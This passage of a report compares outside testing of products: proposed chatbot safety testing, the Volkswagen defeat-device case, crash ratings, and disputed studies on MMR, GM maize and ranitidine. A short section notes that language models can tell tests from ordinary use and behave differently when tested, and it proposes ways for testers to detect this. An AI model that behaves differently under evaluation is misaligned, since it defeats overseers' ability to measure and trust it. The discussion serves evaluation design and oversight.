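Blind grading is complicated because graders need to know an age to judge whether an answer is dangerous. One solution is to remove all signs of the user's age and ask whether each answer would be dangerous for a 13-year-old. The blinding won't be perfect, because some chatbots have a recognisable style, but the definition of "dangerous" matters more. The university could give the transcripts to a second team that writes its own definition and publish both sets of results. If the results differ widely, the regulator would know that the failure rate depends mainly on the definition.

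After testing, each company would get its own transcripts and 30 days to point out errors. If an answer revealed an urgent danger, the university would save the evidence and tell the company at once. The consumer group would see the draft on the same day as the companies and have the same right to comment. It could not cancel the contract after testing began, and its payments would not depend on the findings. These safeguards would not stop researchers from softening their conclusions to win the next grant. Standing institutions between funders and researchers may handle that problem better.

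The common format suits the archive, but the university should add the funder's name. The format records only whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the test, so it doesn't distinguish a university paid by a campaign group from one with public money. The university might also withhold a random third of the scenarios from the public archive and give them only to the regulator, for retesting after companies have had time to fix the problems revealed by the published ones.

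Finally, the contract should define in advance what counts as a reassuring result. If a chatbot failed in 2.1% of conversations with children and 2.0% of those with adults, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.9 to 1.1 percentage points. The university would report that it had found no difference and that any real difference was probably no bigger than about one percentage point. The contract can require the group to link to the full results in any press release, but the group could still decide not to issue one.

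## Vehicle tests paid for by outside bodies: emissions and crash safety

The clearest example of a non-profit's contract leading to enforcement is the Volkswagen emissions case. In November 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit that supplies governments with research on vehicle emissions, asked for proposals to test diesel cars on American roads. West Virginia University won the contract, and its tests led regulators to Volkswagen's emissions fraud. The company eventually agreed to American settlements and penalties worth about $20 billion.

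### Three diesel cars

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars on the road in Europe emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, gases that help form ozone and contribute to asthma. The US had stricter limits, so the ICCT expected diesel cars sold there to be clean and hoped to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible.

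*The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) gives the proposed budget as about $193,662, with several options, and the final award as about $69,387. The award was too small to buy the portable measuring system, which cost about $250,000 according to WVU Magazine. The study was cheap partly because others had already paid for the expertise of the university's laboratory. The laboratory had helped develop such systems after an earlier scandal, in which six makers of truck engines had used software that made the engines run differently in tests.

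The team planned to test cars near its campus and on the way to Florida, but couldn't find diesels to rent. In southern California, it rented a Volkswagen Jetta and a BMW X5 and got a Volkswagen Passat from a private owner. John German of the ICCT recalled in the University of Michigan's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen* that the ICCT had originally chosen a Mercedes-Benz as one of the cars, but the rental agency sold it before testing began. Thiruvengadam, one of the researchers, wrote that serendipity "played a major role" (Thiruvengadam, 2019).

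*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests, which ran from March to May 2013. Analysers in each car sampled the exhaust continuously over five routes: a 70 km motorway route near Los Angeles, city routes in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a hill route that climbed about 1,000 metres. The Passat also made a round trip of nearly 4,000 km to Seattle. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, tested the two Volkswagens in its certification laboratory.

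| Car | Exhaust treatment | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, relative to the limit | On the five road routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen Jetta | A trap that stores nitrogen oxides | About 0.5 times | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | Injection of urea | About 0.4 times | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Injection of urea | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hill route |

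On the Seattle trip, the Passat averaged about six times the emissions limit. MPR News' *How a little lab in West Virginia caught Volkswagen's big cheat* reported that the Volkswagens did not meet the company's claims in any of the road tests. However, the Passat stayed under the limit on flat stretches of motorway with the cruise control on.

The evidence rules out several innocent explanations for the Volkswagens' high emissions on the road. The instruments and crew made the cars roughly 10% heavier than in the laboratory, which is far too little to raise emissions 15-fold. The engines were already warm on the road, which should have lowered emissions. The cars' computers showed no faults, and the team had checked the portable system against CARB's instruments. The Los Angeles city route followed most of the streets on which engineers had based the official laboratory test. The BMW, tested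 on the same routes with the same type of gas analyser, mostly complied.

### Why laboratory tests had missed it

American regulators test cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that works like a treadmill. The main test prescribes the car's speed throughout its 1,874 seconds, so that results from different cars are comparable. This fixed, published driving pattern also made the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen's software detected it and switched the emission controls fully on, then cut them back in normal driving.

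The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave three reasons for missing Volkswagen's cheating, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018). Diesels were a tiny share of American cars and did not seem to merit special attention. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, though the law required it to. The agency also relied on the standard tests and had no check that could catch such a device. Even its programme for testing cars already in use ran them on the same rollers.

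Fox Business' *Audit* reported that outside experts told the auditors there had been no clear warning signs. That seems generous to the EPA. The truck-engine case had shown in the 1990s that manufacturers could use software this way, and regulators had responded with road tests for trucks but not for cars. Volkswagen had also failed to disclose two devices that altered emission controls on about 25,000 of its 1973 cars.

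### From a discrepancy to a violation

The university showed that two cars were far dirtier on the road than in the laboratory, but it did not establish why. Thompson and colleagues speculated that the Jetta's trap stopped cleaning itself while the car burned soot out of a separate filter. Nitrogen oxides rose by 19% to 97% on three routes while the soot was burning, so this could explain only a small part of the excess. The report did not name the makes of the cars, and its conclusions covered only the three tested. Members of the project suspected cheating but did not allege it.

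Nor did the road readings prove a violation. The legal limits applied to the laboratory tests, and there was no on-road compliance test for cars. The law did forbid a "defeat device", a design feature that weakens the emission controls in normal driving without a permitted reason. To show that Volkswagen had used one, regulators had to find out how the cars worked:

1. The researchers presented their data at a conference in March 2014 and delivered the final report on 15 May. The ICCT sent the results to CARB, the EPA and Volkswagen.
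2. CARB, working with the EPA, tested cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen employees replied with data and explanations that pointed to innocent technical faults, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.
3. In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall to update the cars' software. The Justice Department found that updates which the company presented as improvements had also made the software better at recognising a test, by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel.
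4. In May 2015 CARB tested some of the recalled cars. Their emissions had fallen but were still over the limit.
5. The two regulators refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. Without certificates, it could not sell them.
6. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to using a defeat device. The regulators made the case public on 18 September.

Regulators' refusal to certify new cars probably mattered more than any single measurement. Volkswagen had disputed test results for well over a year, and according to the EPA's notice of violation, it confessed only when it became clear that regulators would not issue the certificates.

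Even a defeat device does not prove fraud, since the EPA accepts that one can result from poor design. The evidence of intent came from Volkswagen's admission and a criminal investigation. Prosecutors established that engineers turned to the software after realising they could not design a diesel that would both meet the limits and sell well. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion in criminal and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion.

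The official investigation also went well beyond the cars in the study. Both Volkswagens that the university tested had 2.0-litre engines. In a November 2015 letter, the California Air Resources Board (2015) described using new screening tests on cars with 3.0-litre engines. Volkswagen then told the EPA that all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had a defeat device, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The case covered about 590,000 cars in total. Repairs were slow, and the regulators did not approve the first modification until January 2017.

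The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credited the university and the ICCT with raising the questions that led to the investigation. The EPA added road tests and unannounced variations on the laboratory tests to its testing programme. One of the settlements required Volkswagen to test its cars with the same kind of portable equipment used in the tests that revealed its violations.

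### How much the ICCT's expectations mattered

German said that the ICCT had expected clean cars and was astonished by the readings. His account, and the fact that the choice of cars depended on what was available to rent, make it less likely that anyone chose the cars or routes to embarrass Volkswagen. But these accounts of what the ICCT expected date from after the scandal, and the 2014 report gives a neutral aim, to gain insight into real-world emissions. A statement of the expected result, dated before the tests, would have been better evidence.

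The result was also less inconvenient for the ICCT than it sounds, because the organisation wanted lower emissions and German used the findings to argue for compulsory road testing. Low readings would have supported stricter limits in Europe, while the high readings supported stricter enforcement everywhere. A funder that can use either result has less reason to push for one, which may protect the research better than having no policy views.

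The ICCT's expectations hardly mattered to the Volkswagen case. They may have made the regulators readier to take the results seriously, but CARB then tested the cars in its own laboratory and put its own questions to the company. A campaign group that had set out to catch Volkswagen would have got much the same readings from the same cars on the same roads. Its choice of cars could have distorted only conclusions about diesels in general, as with chatbots picked because of complaints. The ICCT (2014) addressed that wider question in October of that year with an analysis covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips, mostly using data from other organisations.

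### Crash ratings and the companies' response

Crash testing shows that outside tests can also change products without an enforcement case. Euro NCAP, a European programme that crashes new cars and publishes star ratings, released its first results in February 1997. Its early backers included the British and Swedish transport authorities, the international motoring federation FIA and a consumer testing group. Their interests differed, so no single funder's priorities determined the tests.

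Euro NCAP's first round of tests covered seven small cars. The Rover 100 got one star, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. Carmakers objected that the tests were so severe that no car could earn four stars, then the top rating for protecting adults, but Volvo's S40 earned four in July 1997. Euro NCAP later added a fifth star, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn it.

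In the main frontal test, a car hit a deformable barrier at 64 km/h. The EU's legal test, which began to apply to new models in 1998, used a similar barrier at 56 km/h. A car could therefore pass the legal test and still get a poor rating, which gave manufacturers something to compete on. Because the legal test and the ratings began at almost the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed to the improvement in car design.

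The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) does similar work in the US. Car insurers founded it in 1959 and fund it. In 1995 it began rating cars in offset frontal crashes, which hit only part of the car's front. Insurers pay for injuries, so they gain from safer cars and would lose money from a falsely reassuring rating. A drug company that funds its own trials has the opposite incentive, because it can profit from a falsely reassuring result.

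But the insurers' interests differ from the public's. They benefit from a new safety feature while car buyers pay for it, so they have little reason to ask whether it is worth the price. They also have more reason to study losses that they insure than other harms from cars, such as pollution, which is a form of agenda steering. The ratings can be checked against deaths on the road. In the institute's own analysis, drivers of cars with the top rating in its original offset test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. Some of that difference may arise because people who buy highly rated cars drive more carefully.

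Carmakers learned to design for these tests too. In 2012 the IIHS introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Most of the first cars tested did badly, and manufacturers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. Some manufacturers had reinforced the driver's side more than the passenger's side. This was legal and did make drivers safer, but the rating had overstated how well the cars protected everyone in them. The institute responded by rating the passenger's side as well.

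### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

In the Volkswagen case, the law set a numerical limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile and banned defeat devices. The AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks has no such limit, so an outside group can measure how often a model misbehaves without knowing what rate would be illegal. Ratings avoid this problem because they only need to compare products. For enforcement, carmakers' duty to disclose may be the more useful precedent. They must tell the EPA about any feature that changes how the emission controls operate, and a regulator could likewise require AI developers to report anything they know of that makes a model behave differently when tested.

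Such differences can arise without intent, because language models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use without being programmed to. Testers can adapt the method used on Volkswagen's cars by running the developer's own published test on a model and then giving it similar tasks in realistic conditions. A large gap between the two results would be worth investigating even where the law sets no limit. Like the road tests, though, it would not prove cheating.

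Anyone can buy or rent a car. The university got its cars from rental agencies and a private owner, so Volkswagen had no chance to prepare them. Volkswagen could alter cars it had already sold only by recalling them, and CARB could then test the recalled cars. Anyone can also open an account with a chatbot, but the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can change it without a recall and may be able to identify testers from their prompts. Downloadable models are much more like cars, because the tester's copy stays the same. Outsiders have no access to models that a developer uses only internally.

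Silent updates could also make a chatbot's rating out of date before most customers see it, whereas a crash rating remains valid for as long as the manufacturer makes the same design, usually several years. A body rating chatbots would have to retest them continually, which costs more than a single study.

Vehicle emissions are a physical quantity, so two laboratories can agree on how many grams of a gas came out of an exhaust pipe. Some AI tests are nearly as objective, such as whether an agent opened a file that its instructions told it to leave alone. But whether a chatbot manipulated someone depends on how manipulation is defined, and the score can also depend on the testing software. This difference is real, but emissions results also depend on test conditions. The Passat's emissions ranged from below the limit to 20 times above it depending on the road, though the excess was so large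 that the choice of routes didn't change the conclusion. If a civil society group finds that a chatbot fails in 4% of conversations and the developer reports 2%, the gap is small enough that the company could plausibly blame the group's choice of prompts.

CARB could follow up on the test results because it had a laboratory, engineers who could question Volkswagen's explanations, and the power to keep new cars off the market. According to Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*, European authorities received the same information and did not investigate. Transport & Environment is a campaign group that wanted tougher European testing, so its account is not neutral. It attributed Europe's weakness partly to a system in which carmakers could choose which national authority certified their cars and paid directly for the service.

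General-purpose AI models don't need a certificate before they go on sale in the EU, so the Commission can't withhold one while it waits for an explanation. It would have to use its powers under the AI Act instead. The British and American testing bodies have no comparable powers.

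## Disputed studies behind campaigns and lawsuits: vaccines, maize and ranitidine

California's regulator tested Volkswagen's cars itself and confirmed the university's road measurements. Research tied to a campaign or a lawsuit doesn't always survive such a check. In 1998, Andrew Wakefield linked the MMR vaccine to autism, but he hid his financial interests and misreported his patients' histories. In 2012, Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumours in rats fed genetically modified maize. He named his funders, but he used too few rats to support the claim. In 2019, Valisure, an American laboratory, reported huge amounts of a probable carcinogen in the heartburn drug ranitidine. The laboratory's test had created nearly all of the carcinogen, but the drug did have a fault, and the US drug regulator had it taken off the market.

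### Twelve children and the MMR vaccine

Wakefield worked at the Royal Free Hospital in London. In February 1998 he and 12 colleagues published a paper in the *Lancet* describing 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. The parents of eight of them linked the first signs to the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The team wrote that it had not proved a connection, but at a press conference about the paper Wakefield recommended giving children three separate vaccines instead.

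By then Wakefield had been working for two years with Richard Barr, a solicitor preparing a claim against the vaccine's makers. The Legal Aid Board, which paid for lawsuits with public money, had provided about £55,000 for research on children whose families might join the claim. The paper did not mention this. The journalist Brian Deer revealed the payment in 2004, and the *Lancet*'s editor said he would have rejected the paper if he had known. Deer (2006), in *MMR doctor given legal aid thousands*, put Wakefield's own fees at more than £400,000, out of £3.4 million that the legal aid fund paid to doctors and scientists recruited for the case. Deer (2011), in *How the vaccine crisis was meant to make money*, also described a secret scheme to profit from the scare.

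Full disclosure would not have rescued the design, because the study had no comparison group. Suppose that doctors vaccinate 600,000 children a year at about 13 months, and that 1 in 1,000 of them first shows signs of autism in the following year for unrelated reasons. If those first signs are equally likely on any day, the number of children who show them within two weeks of the injection is

600,000 × 0.001 × 14 ÷ 365 = 23 a year

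Anyone who looked for eight such children through campaigners and a solicitor would probably find them.

The case histories were also wrong. *How the case against the MMR vaccine was fixed* (Deer, 2011) compared the paper with the children's records and found discrepancies in all 12 cases. Five children had shown signs of developmental problems before vaccination, though the paper described all 12 as previously normal. The paper also counted only eight of the 11 families who had blamed the vaccine. Omitting the other three, whose children's problems began months later, made symptoms seem to follow vaccination within two weeks.

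The Medical Research Council convened a group of experts within a month of publication. They found no evidence of a link, and the government kept recommending MMR. The misconduct case took until 2010. After 217 days of hearings, the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly and had put children through invasive tests without proper ethical approval. The *Lancet* retracted the paper that February, and the council struck him off the medical register in May.

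Wakefield still defends the work. When ten of the 13 authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004, he and two others replied that he had never concealed the legal aid money and that the paper had never claimed a causal link, according to Powerbase's *Andrew Wakefield*. He has also said the money was for a separate study. His supporters argue that the paper described clinical care, not research. The High Court gave them some support in 2012, when it overturned the findings against his senior colleague John Walker-Smith because the council had not properly considered that question. But this doesn't explain the misreported histories, and the judge added that no respectable body of opinion still supported the vaccine theory.

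Denmark already kept records of every child's vaccinations and diagnoses, so the scientific question could be settled fairly cheaply. In 2002 researchers used these records to compare 537,303 children and found no increase in autism among the vaccinated (relative risk 0.92, confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). The scare cost far more, including about £15 million in legal aid for a lawsuit that collapsed. The share of English two-year-olds with the vaccine fell from 92% to 80%, and confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to more than 1,300 in 2008. The paper was not the only cause, because newspapers kept the story going for years.

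### Two hundred rats and a modified maize

Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen, fed rats for two years on NK603, a maize that Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller Roundup. The study cost about €3.2 million, which came from an association whose members included the supermarket chains Auchan and Carrefour, the Charles Léopold Mayer foundation, the French research ministry, and CRIIGEN, a group co-founded by Séralini and critical of modified crops. The paper acknowledged all these backers but declared no conflict of interest, although Carrefour was advertising meat from animals raised without modified feed and Séralini was about to publish a book on the subject.

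He divided 200 rats into 20 groups of ten. For each sex, one group got ordinary maize and plain water. The other nine got modified maize, modified maize sprayed with Roundup, or Roundup in their water, each at three doses. Two of the ten control females died early, compared with up to seven of the ten in each treated group.

That sounds alarming, but groups of ten vary a lot by chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.07 for two deaths against seven, even before any correction for picking the worst of nine groups. Suppose that neither the maize nor the weedkiller has any effect and every rat has a 40% chance of dying early. The chance of seven or more deaths in a given group is then 5.5%, and the chance that this happens in at least one of the nine treated groups is

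1 − (1 − 0.055)^9 = 40%

The control group has about one chance in six of losing two rats or fewer. With 50 rats in each group, the same percentages would almost never occur by chance. International guidelines recommend at least 50 rats of each sex per group for cancer studies. The choice of strain added to the problem, because Sprague-Dawley rats often develop tumours in old age without any treatment.

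Journalists who wanted to read the paper before publication had to sign an agreement not to discuss it with other scientists. Those who broke the agreement could be billed for the cost of the study. The first news reports therefore had no independent comment, and they ran with photographs of rats with very large tumours.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU agency that assesses food risks, responded within weeks. EFSA (2012) concluded that the study used too few animals to distinguish effects of the treatment from chance. The Danish institute DTU Food said a peer-reviewed journal should not have published the article. Séralini refused to give EFSA more data until it disclosed the basis for its own assessment of NK603, and his group listed almost 200 scientists who backed him, as AFP (2012) reported. In its final verdict that November, *Séralini et al. study conclusions not supported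 by data*, EFSA said it had no need to re-examine the maize. Kenya banned imports of genetically modified food the same month, citing the study, and did not lift the ban until 2022.

Séralini's best defence is that Monsanto had used similar numbers of rats in its own tests, which regulators accepted. This is a fair complaint about double standards, but Monsanto's tests lasted only 90 days, and young rats seldom get tumours. He also says that he designed a study of general toxicity, not cancer. The guidelines recommend at least 20 rats of each sex per group even for a two-year toxicity study.

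The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor had found no fraud but said the results were inconclusive, an unusual ground for retraction. Documents from later lawsuits over Roundup showed that Monsanto staff had encouraged scientists to write to the journal, and that the editor had signed a consulting agreement with the company in 2012. He said he was not under contract when he retracted the paper. Another journal republished it in 2014, this time with the raw data, after checking only that the scientific content had not changed.

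Governments then paid for larger or more detailed studies. The EU gave about €3 million to G-TwYST, a project that fed NK603 to rats for two years. It used a different strain of rat from Séralini's, with 50 of each sex per group, and invited campaigners and companies to comment on its plans. The French environment ministry spent about €2.5 million on GMO90+, a six-month study. Neither study found that the maize did any harm. A third project, GRACE, received about €6 million from the EU and began shortly before Séralini's paper appeared. It found no harm from a different modified maize.

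The two direct follow-ups cost about €5.5 million, more than the original study. They did not test Roundup alone in drinking water, so they did not resolve his claims about the weedkiller. The EU has since created a legal power to order verification studies when evidence conflicts.

### A drug that broke down in the test

Valisure ran an online pharmacy and a laboratory that tested the drugs it sold. In September 2019 it petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to recall ranitidine, best known as Zantac. Valisure (2019) reported that every product it tested contained 2.4 million to 3.3 million nanograms of NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, per tablet. The FDA's daily limit is 96 nanograms.

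The petition disclosed Valisure's business and asked the FDA to require independent testing of drugs, which would have benefited the company. Valisure's other interests were harder to see. In 2019 it sued GSK, the drug's original maker, under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of what they recover for the government, according to HBW Insight's *Valisure Puts FDA Under Microscope In Complaint On Ranitidine Tests*. The law keeps such suits secret at first. GSK later settled for $67.5 million, of which Valisure could get up to 30%, or about $20 million, according to Legal Newsline's *75K Zantac lawsuits tossed by Del. judge after experts DQ'd*. (Legal Newsline belongs to the US Chamber of Commerce, which campaigns against lawsuits of this kind.) In 2022 Valisure's lawyer also offered to test Unilever's aerosols for $1.25 million up front and $250,000 a month, with the results kept confidential,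 according to a court filing reported by Legal Newsline.

For its main tests, the laboratory followed an FDA protocol for finding NDMA in drugs. A machine heats the sample to 130 °C for 15 minutes, which drives any NDMA into the air above it for measurement. Most drugs withstand this, but the ranitidine molecule contains both of the parts that combine to make NDMA, and the heat breaks it down and releases them. Three million nanograms is 3 milligrams, or 2% of the weight of the drug in a 150-milligram tablet.

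Valisure suspected the oven and explained this in the petition. It then repeated the tests at body temperature, 37 °C, adding sodium nitrite, a preservative in cured meat, to some of the samples:

| Conditions at 37 °C | Sodium nitrite added | NDMA per tablet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tablet alone | None | Not detected |
| Artificial stomach fluid | None | Not detected |
| Artificial stomach fluid | 69 mg | Not detected |
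| Artificial stomach fluid | 173 mg | 23,600 ng |
| Artificial stomach fluid | 345 mg | 304,500 ng |

An expert for the people who later sued said the largest amount of nitrite was close to a lethal dose. The tests without nitrite could have missed amounts slightly above the FDA's limit, because the method could not detect less than 100 nanograms.

The FDA needed a method that did not heat the drug. On 2 October it called Valisure's method unsuitable but described the levels of NDMA in ranitidine as "unacceptable", Becker's Hospital Review reported. The FDA found NDMA in every sample in its published tests. The amounts were about 10 to 360 nanograms per pill, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on All Pending Daubert Motions and Defendants' Summary Judgment Motion* (2022). The highest was about one nine-thousandth of Valisure's highest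 reading. By the FDA's estimate, taking 96 nanograms every day for 70 years adds a cancer risk of 1 in 100,000.

The agency still asked companies to withdraw the drug in April 2020, because NDMA built up in some products over time and in warm storage, so nobody could be sure that a given bottle was within the limit. Another laboratory, Emery Pharma, had sent the agency evidence of this in January. When Emery stored the raw drug at 70 °C, the NDMA in a 150-milligram dose rose from 18 to 142 nanograms in 12 days. At 25 °C it did not increase significantly. Emery also heated four finished products but published results only for the one that accumulated the most NDMA.

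Valisure's chief executive defended the company in Pharmaceutical Technology (2019), pointing out that it was the first to alert regulators and was using equipment the FDA recommended. In the hot test, eight of ten heartburn drugs produced no detectable NDMA, so the problem lay partly in the ranitidine molecule. GSK had reason to know this, because a company scientist found in 1982 that the drug could form NDMA under certain stomach conditions. The company kept that study confidential, according to Legal Newsline's *GSK beats shareholder class action over Zantac mess*. When the FDA (2025) approved a reformulated version, it required labels telling patients to keep the tablets dry and use them within 90 days, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA clears reformulated ranitidine after 5-year recall*.

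Later research has given less support to Valisure's claim that ranitidine turns into NDMA inside the body. The claim relied on a Stanford study that had found over 40,000 nanograms of NDMA in volunteers' urine, but the researchers retracted the study because their equipment had also created NDMA. FDA scientists then ran a trial with a method designed to avoid this problem and found no evidence that people who took ranitidine formed NDMA from it, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. A separate laboratory analysis suggested that a standard dose could produce more than 10,000 nanograms. In an accompanying commentary quoted by RAPS, the pharmacist C. Michael White wrote that the results pointed to a need to investigate other drugs with similar chemistry. The FDA trial is better evidence about patients because it measured what happened in people.

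The FDA had tested 1,500 samples by the time it asked companies to withdraw ranitidine, according to HBW Insight. Patients went without the drug for more than five years. GSK paid $2.2 billion to settle about 80,000 lawsuits without admitting liability.

### How courts screen evidence made for lawsuits

In American federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear a scientific expert. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court case, and Rule 702 of the rules of evidence, the judge must check that the expert's method is reliable, for instance by asking whether it has been tested and peer reviewed and how often it goes wrong. When *Daubert* returned to the appeal court in 1995, the judges also asked whether the research came from the expert's independent work or had been done for the testimony. Research done for a lawsuit is still admissible, but it needs other signs of quality, such as peer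 review. A 2023 amendment to Rule 702 made explicit that the side calling the expert must show that the opinion is probably reliable.

People who blamed ranitidine for their cancer began suing as soon as Valisure published its petition. They first had to prove general causation, that the drug can cause cancer at the doses people actually took. They dropped Valisure's measurements and hired Dr Najafi, the head of Emery Pharma, to make new ones. His earlier results had been similar to the FDA's, but after the plaintiffs' lawyers hired him, he found an average of about 1,000 nanograms per pill, more than ten times as much.

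This looks like result steering, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because much of the ranitidine for the later tests came from the manufacturers after the withdrawal, and NDMA accumulates as the drug ages. The judge excluded his results because of how he got them. She found, among other problems, that the plaintiffs' scientists had not properly documented their experiments or justified the conclusions they drew from the data.

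The method of calculating risk mattered even more than the measurements. One of the plaintiffs' experts used Najafi's figures to conclude that 18 months of ranitidine could raise the risk of cancer by more than 50%. Suppose instead that risk rises in proportion to the total dose, starting from the FDA's figure. One pill a day with 1,000 nanograms of NDMA would then add a risk of

(1,000 ÷ 96) × (1.5 ÷ 70) × 1/100,000 = about 2 in a million

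A 50% increase in a cancer that 2% of people get would mean one extra case per 100 people, which is thousands of times greater. Other experts relied on studies of processed meat and rubber-factory fumes, which both contain other carcinogens. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that no scientist outside the litigation had concluded that ranitidine causes cancer. In December 2022 it excluded the plaintiffs' experts on general causation and ruled for the companies.

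The plaintiffs argue on appeal that the judge weighed the science herself instead of just checking the experts' methods, according to Courthouse News' *11th Circuit open to reviving class action over heartburn drug* (2025). D'Annunzio (2026) reported in *Pa. Federal Zantac Cases Grouped, Await 11th Circ. Ruling* that the appeal court had still not ruled as of 20 November 2026.

State courts have ruled differently on similar evidence. Judges in California and Illinois allowed such experts to testify, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A Delaware judge did too in 2024, but the state's Supreme Court reversed that decision in July 2025. It held that the judge had wrongly started from a presumption in favour of admitting experts, and that an expert has to link the disease to the product itself, not just to a chemical in it. The trial court then dismissed every case filed before 1 December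 2025, roughly 75,000 of them (Jones, 2026, *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). People who sued later may still offer new evidence. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers had told Claims Journal (2025) that newer research would "easily" meet the standard. In July 2026 a Florida state appeal court also upheld a judgment for the manufacturers, according to King & Spalding, a law firm that represented one of them.

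That same month, by contrast, a federal appeal court in New York overturned the exclusion of four experts who link the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) in pregnancy to autism or ADHD, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Vacates Expert Exclusions, Restores Suits In Acetaminophen-Autism MDL* (2026). Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, complains that the judges asked whether the experts' methods were generally accepted, when the 2023 amendment requires them to ask whether the experts applied those methods reliably. The outcome of a case can therefore still depend on which court hears it.

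The FDA's withdrawal of ranitidine and the Florida federal ruling are compatible. A regulator can remove a drug over a risk of 1 in 100,000 when patients have good alternatives, but a plaintiff has to show that the drug can cause the disease, and a risk of that size is too small to observe in any study of patients.

### Checks that would have caught the problems

Wakefield's editor needed to know who was paying him, but a funding declaration would not have exposed the false case histories. That required comparing the paper with the medical records, which took years because the records were confidential. Transcripts of chatbot tests are much easier to share, at least when they contain no real user's conversations.

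A statistician who read Séralini's plan before the feeding began could have pointed out the problem with his group sizes, for a tiny fraction of what the follow-up trials cost. Disclosing more about his funding would have added little, since readers already knew who most of his backers were. If journalists had been allowed to consult other scientists, the first news reports would have included the objection to the group sizes.

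Valisure made a measurement error, and the best remedy was to measure again by a different method. AI testers can make the same mistake when they give a model extreme instructions to see whether it will misbehave. Such a test may reveal a real weakness, as the hot oven did, but the failure rate is a poor guide to what ordinary users will encounter. Testers should report the rate under normal use next to the extreme one. Valisure included its results at body temperature, but several pages after the figure of three million nanograms.

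The FDA handled the petition sensibly. It rejected Valisure's figure, ran its own tests and found a smaller but real problem. If it had dismissed the petition because of Valisure's faulty method or commercial interests, an unstable drug would have stayed on sale.

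## Institutions built to keep paid research independent

Contract terms can't stop researchers from hoping the same funder will pay for their next study. In several regulated fields, governments have put a permanent body or a legal procedure between the people who pay for research and the people who do it.

### Joint funding at arm's length

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston funds research on air pollution and health, and the EPA and the vehicle industry typically each pay half. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, traces HEI to a 1977 law that required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The EPA and the companies got on badly and produced rival research to defend their positions. In 1980 they launched HEI to produce science that both could trust. Greenbaum was HEI's president, so this is an insider's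 account.

Greenbaum and Health Effects Institute's *HEI's Research and Review Processes* describe the procedure:

1. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on a board of directors. The board appoints scientists to a Research Committee and a Review Committee without needing the sponsors' approval.
2. Every five years HEI draws up a research plan. Sponsors advise on it, and so do non-governmental organisations and outside scientists.
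3. The Research Committee invites applications. A temporary panel judges their scientific quality, the committee chooses among them, and the board checks how it chose.
4. The Research Committee supervises each study until the researchers hand in their final report. Its involvement then ends.
5. The Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
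6. HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, whatever the findings.

People who choose and supervise a study have a stake in its success, so the Health Effects Institute (HEI) has other people evaluate it. Carmakers and the EPA don't decide who gets grants, so researchers who want another one gain little by pleasing them. HEI takes no positions on policy, because its board worried that people would read later findings as support for positions HEI had already taken.

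These rules mainly prevent sponsors from steering the results. Sponsors still help set the agenda, although their opposing interests limit how much either side can influence it. If both sides would rather avoid a question, outside scientists or campaign groups have to get it into the plan.

GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by the audit office of Congress, found that officials at the EPA and in the industry considered HEI's work credible and objective, though researchers had completed only 4 of the 49 projects at that point. The EPA rated at least 44% of the research as highly relevant to current regulation. It may have rated the rest lower, probably in part because sponsors were kept out of the choice of studies to protect HEI's independence.

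Joint funding also depends on both sponsors continuing to pay. The EPA gave the Health Effects Institute (HEI) $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). EPA's current five-year grant, which began in September 2025, is $15 million, according to the contracts database HigherGov. If HEI wants to keep the two halves equal, it must take less from one sponsor when the other cuts its funding. HEI has found some money elsewhere, and in 2025 it listed ExxonMobil and Coefficient Giving among its supporters.

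### The reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities study

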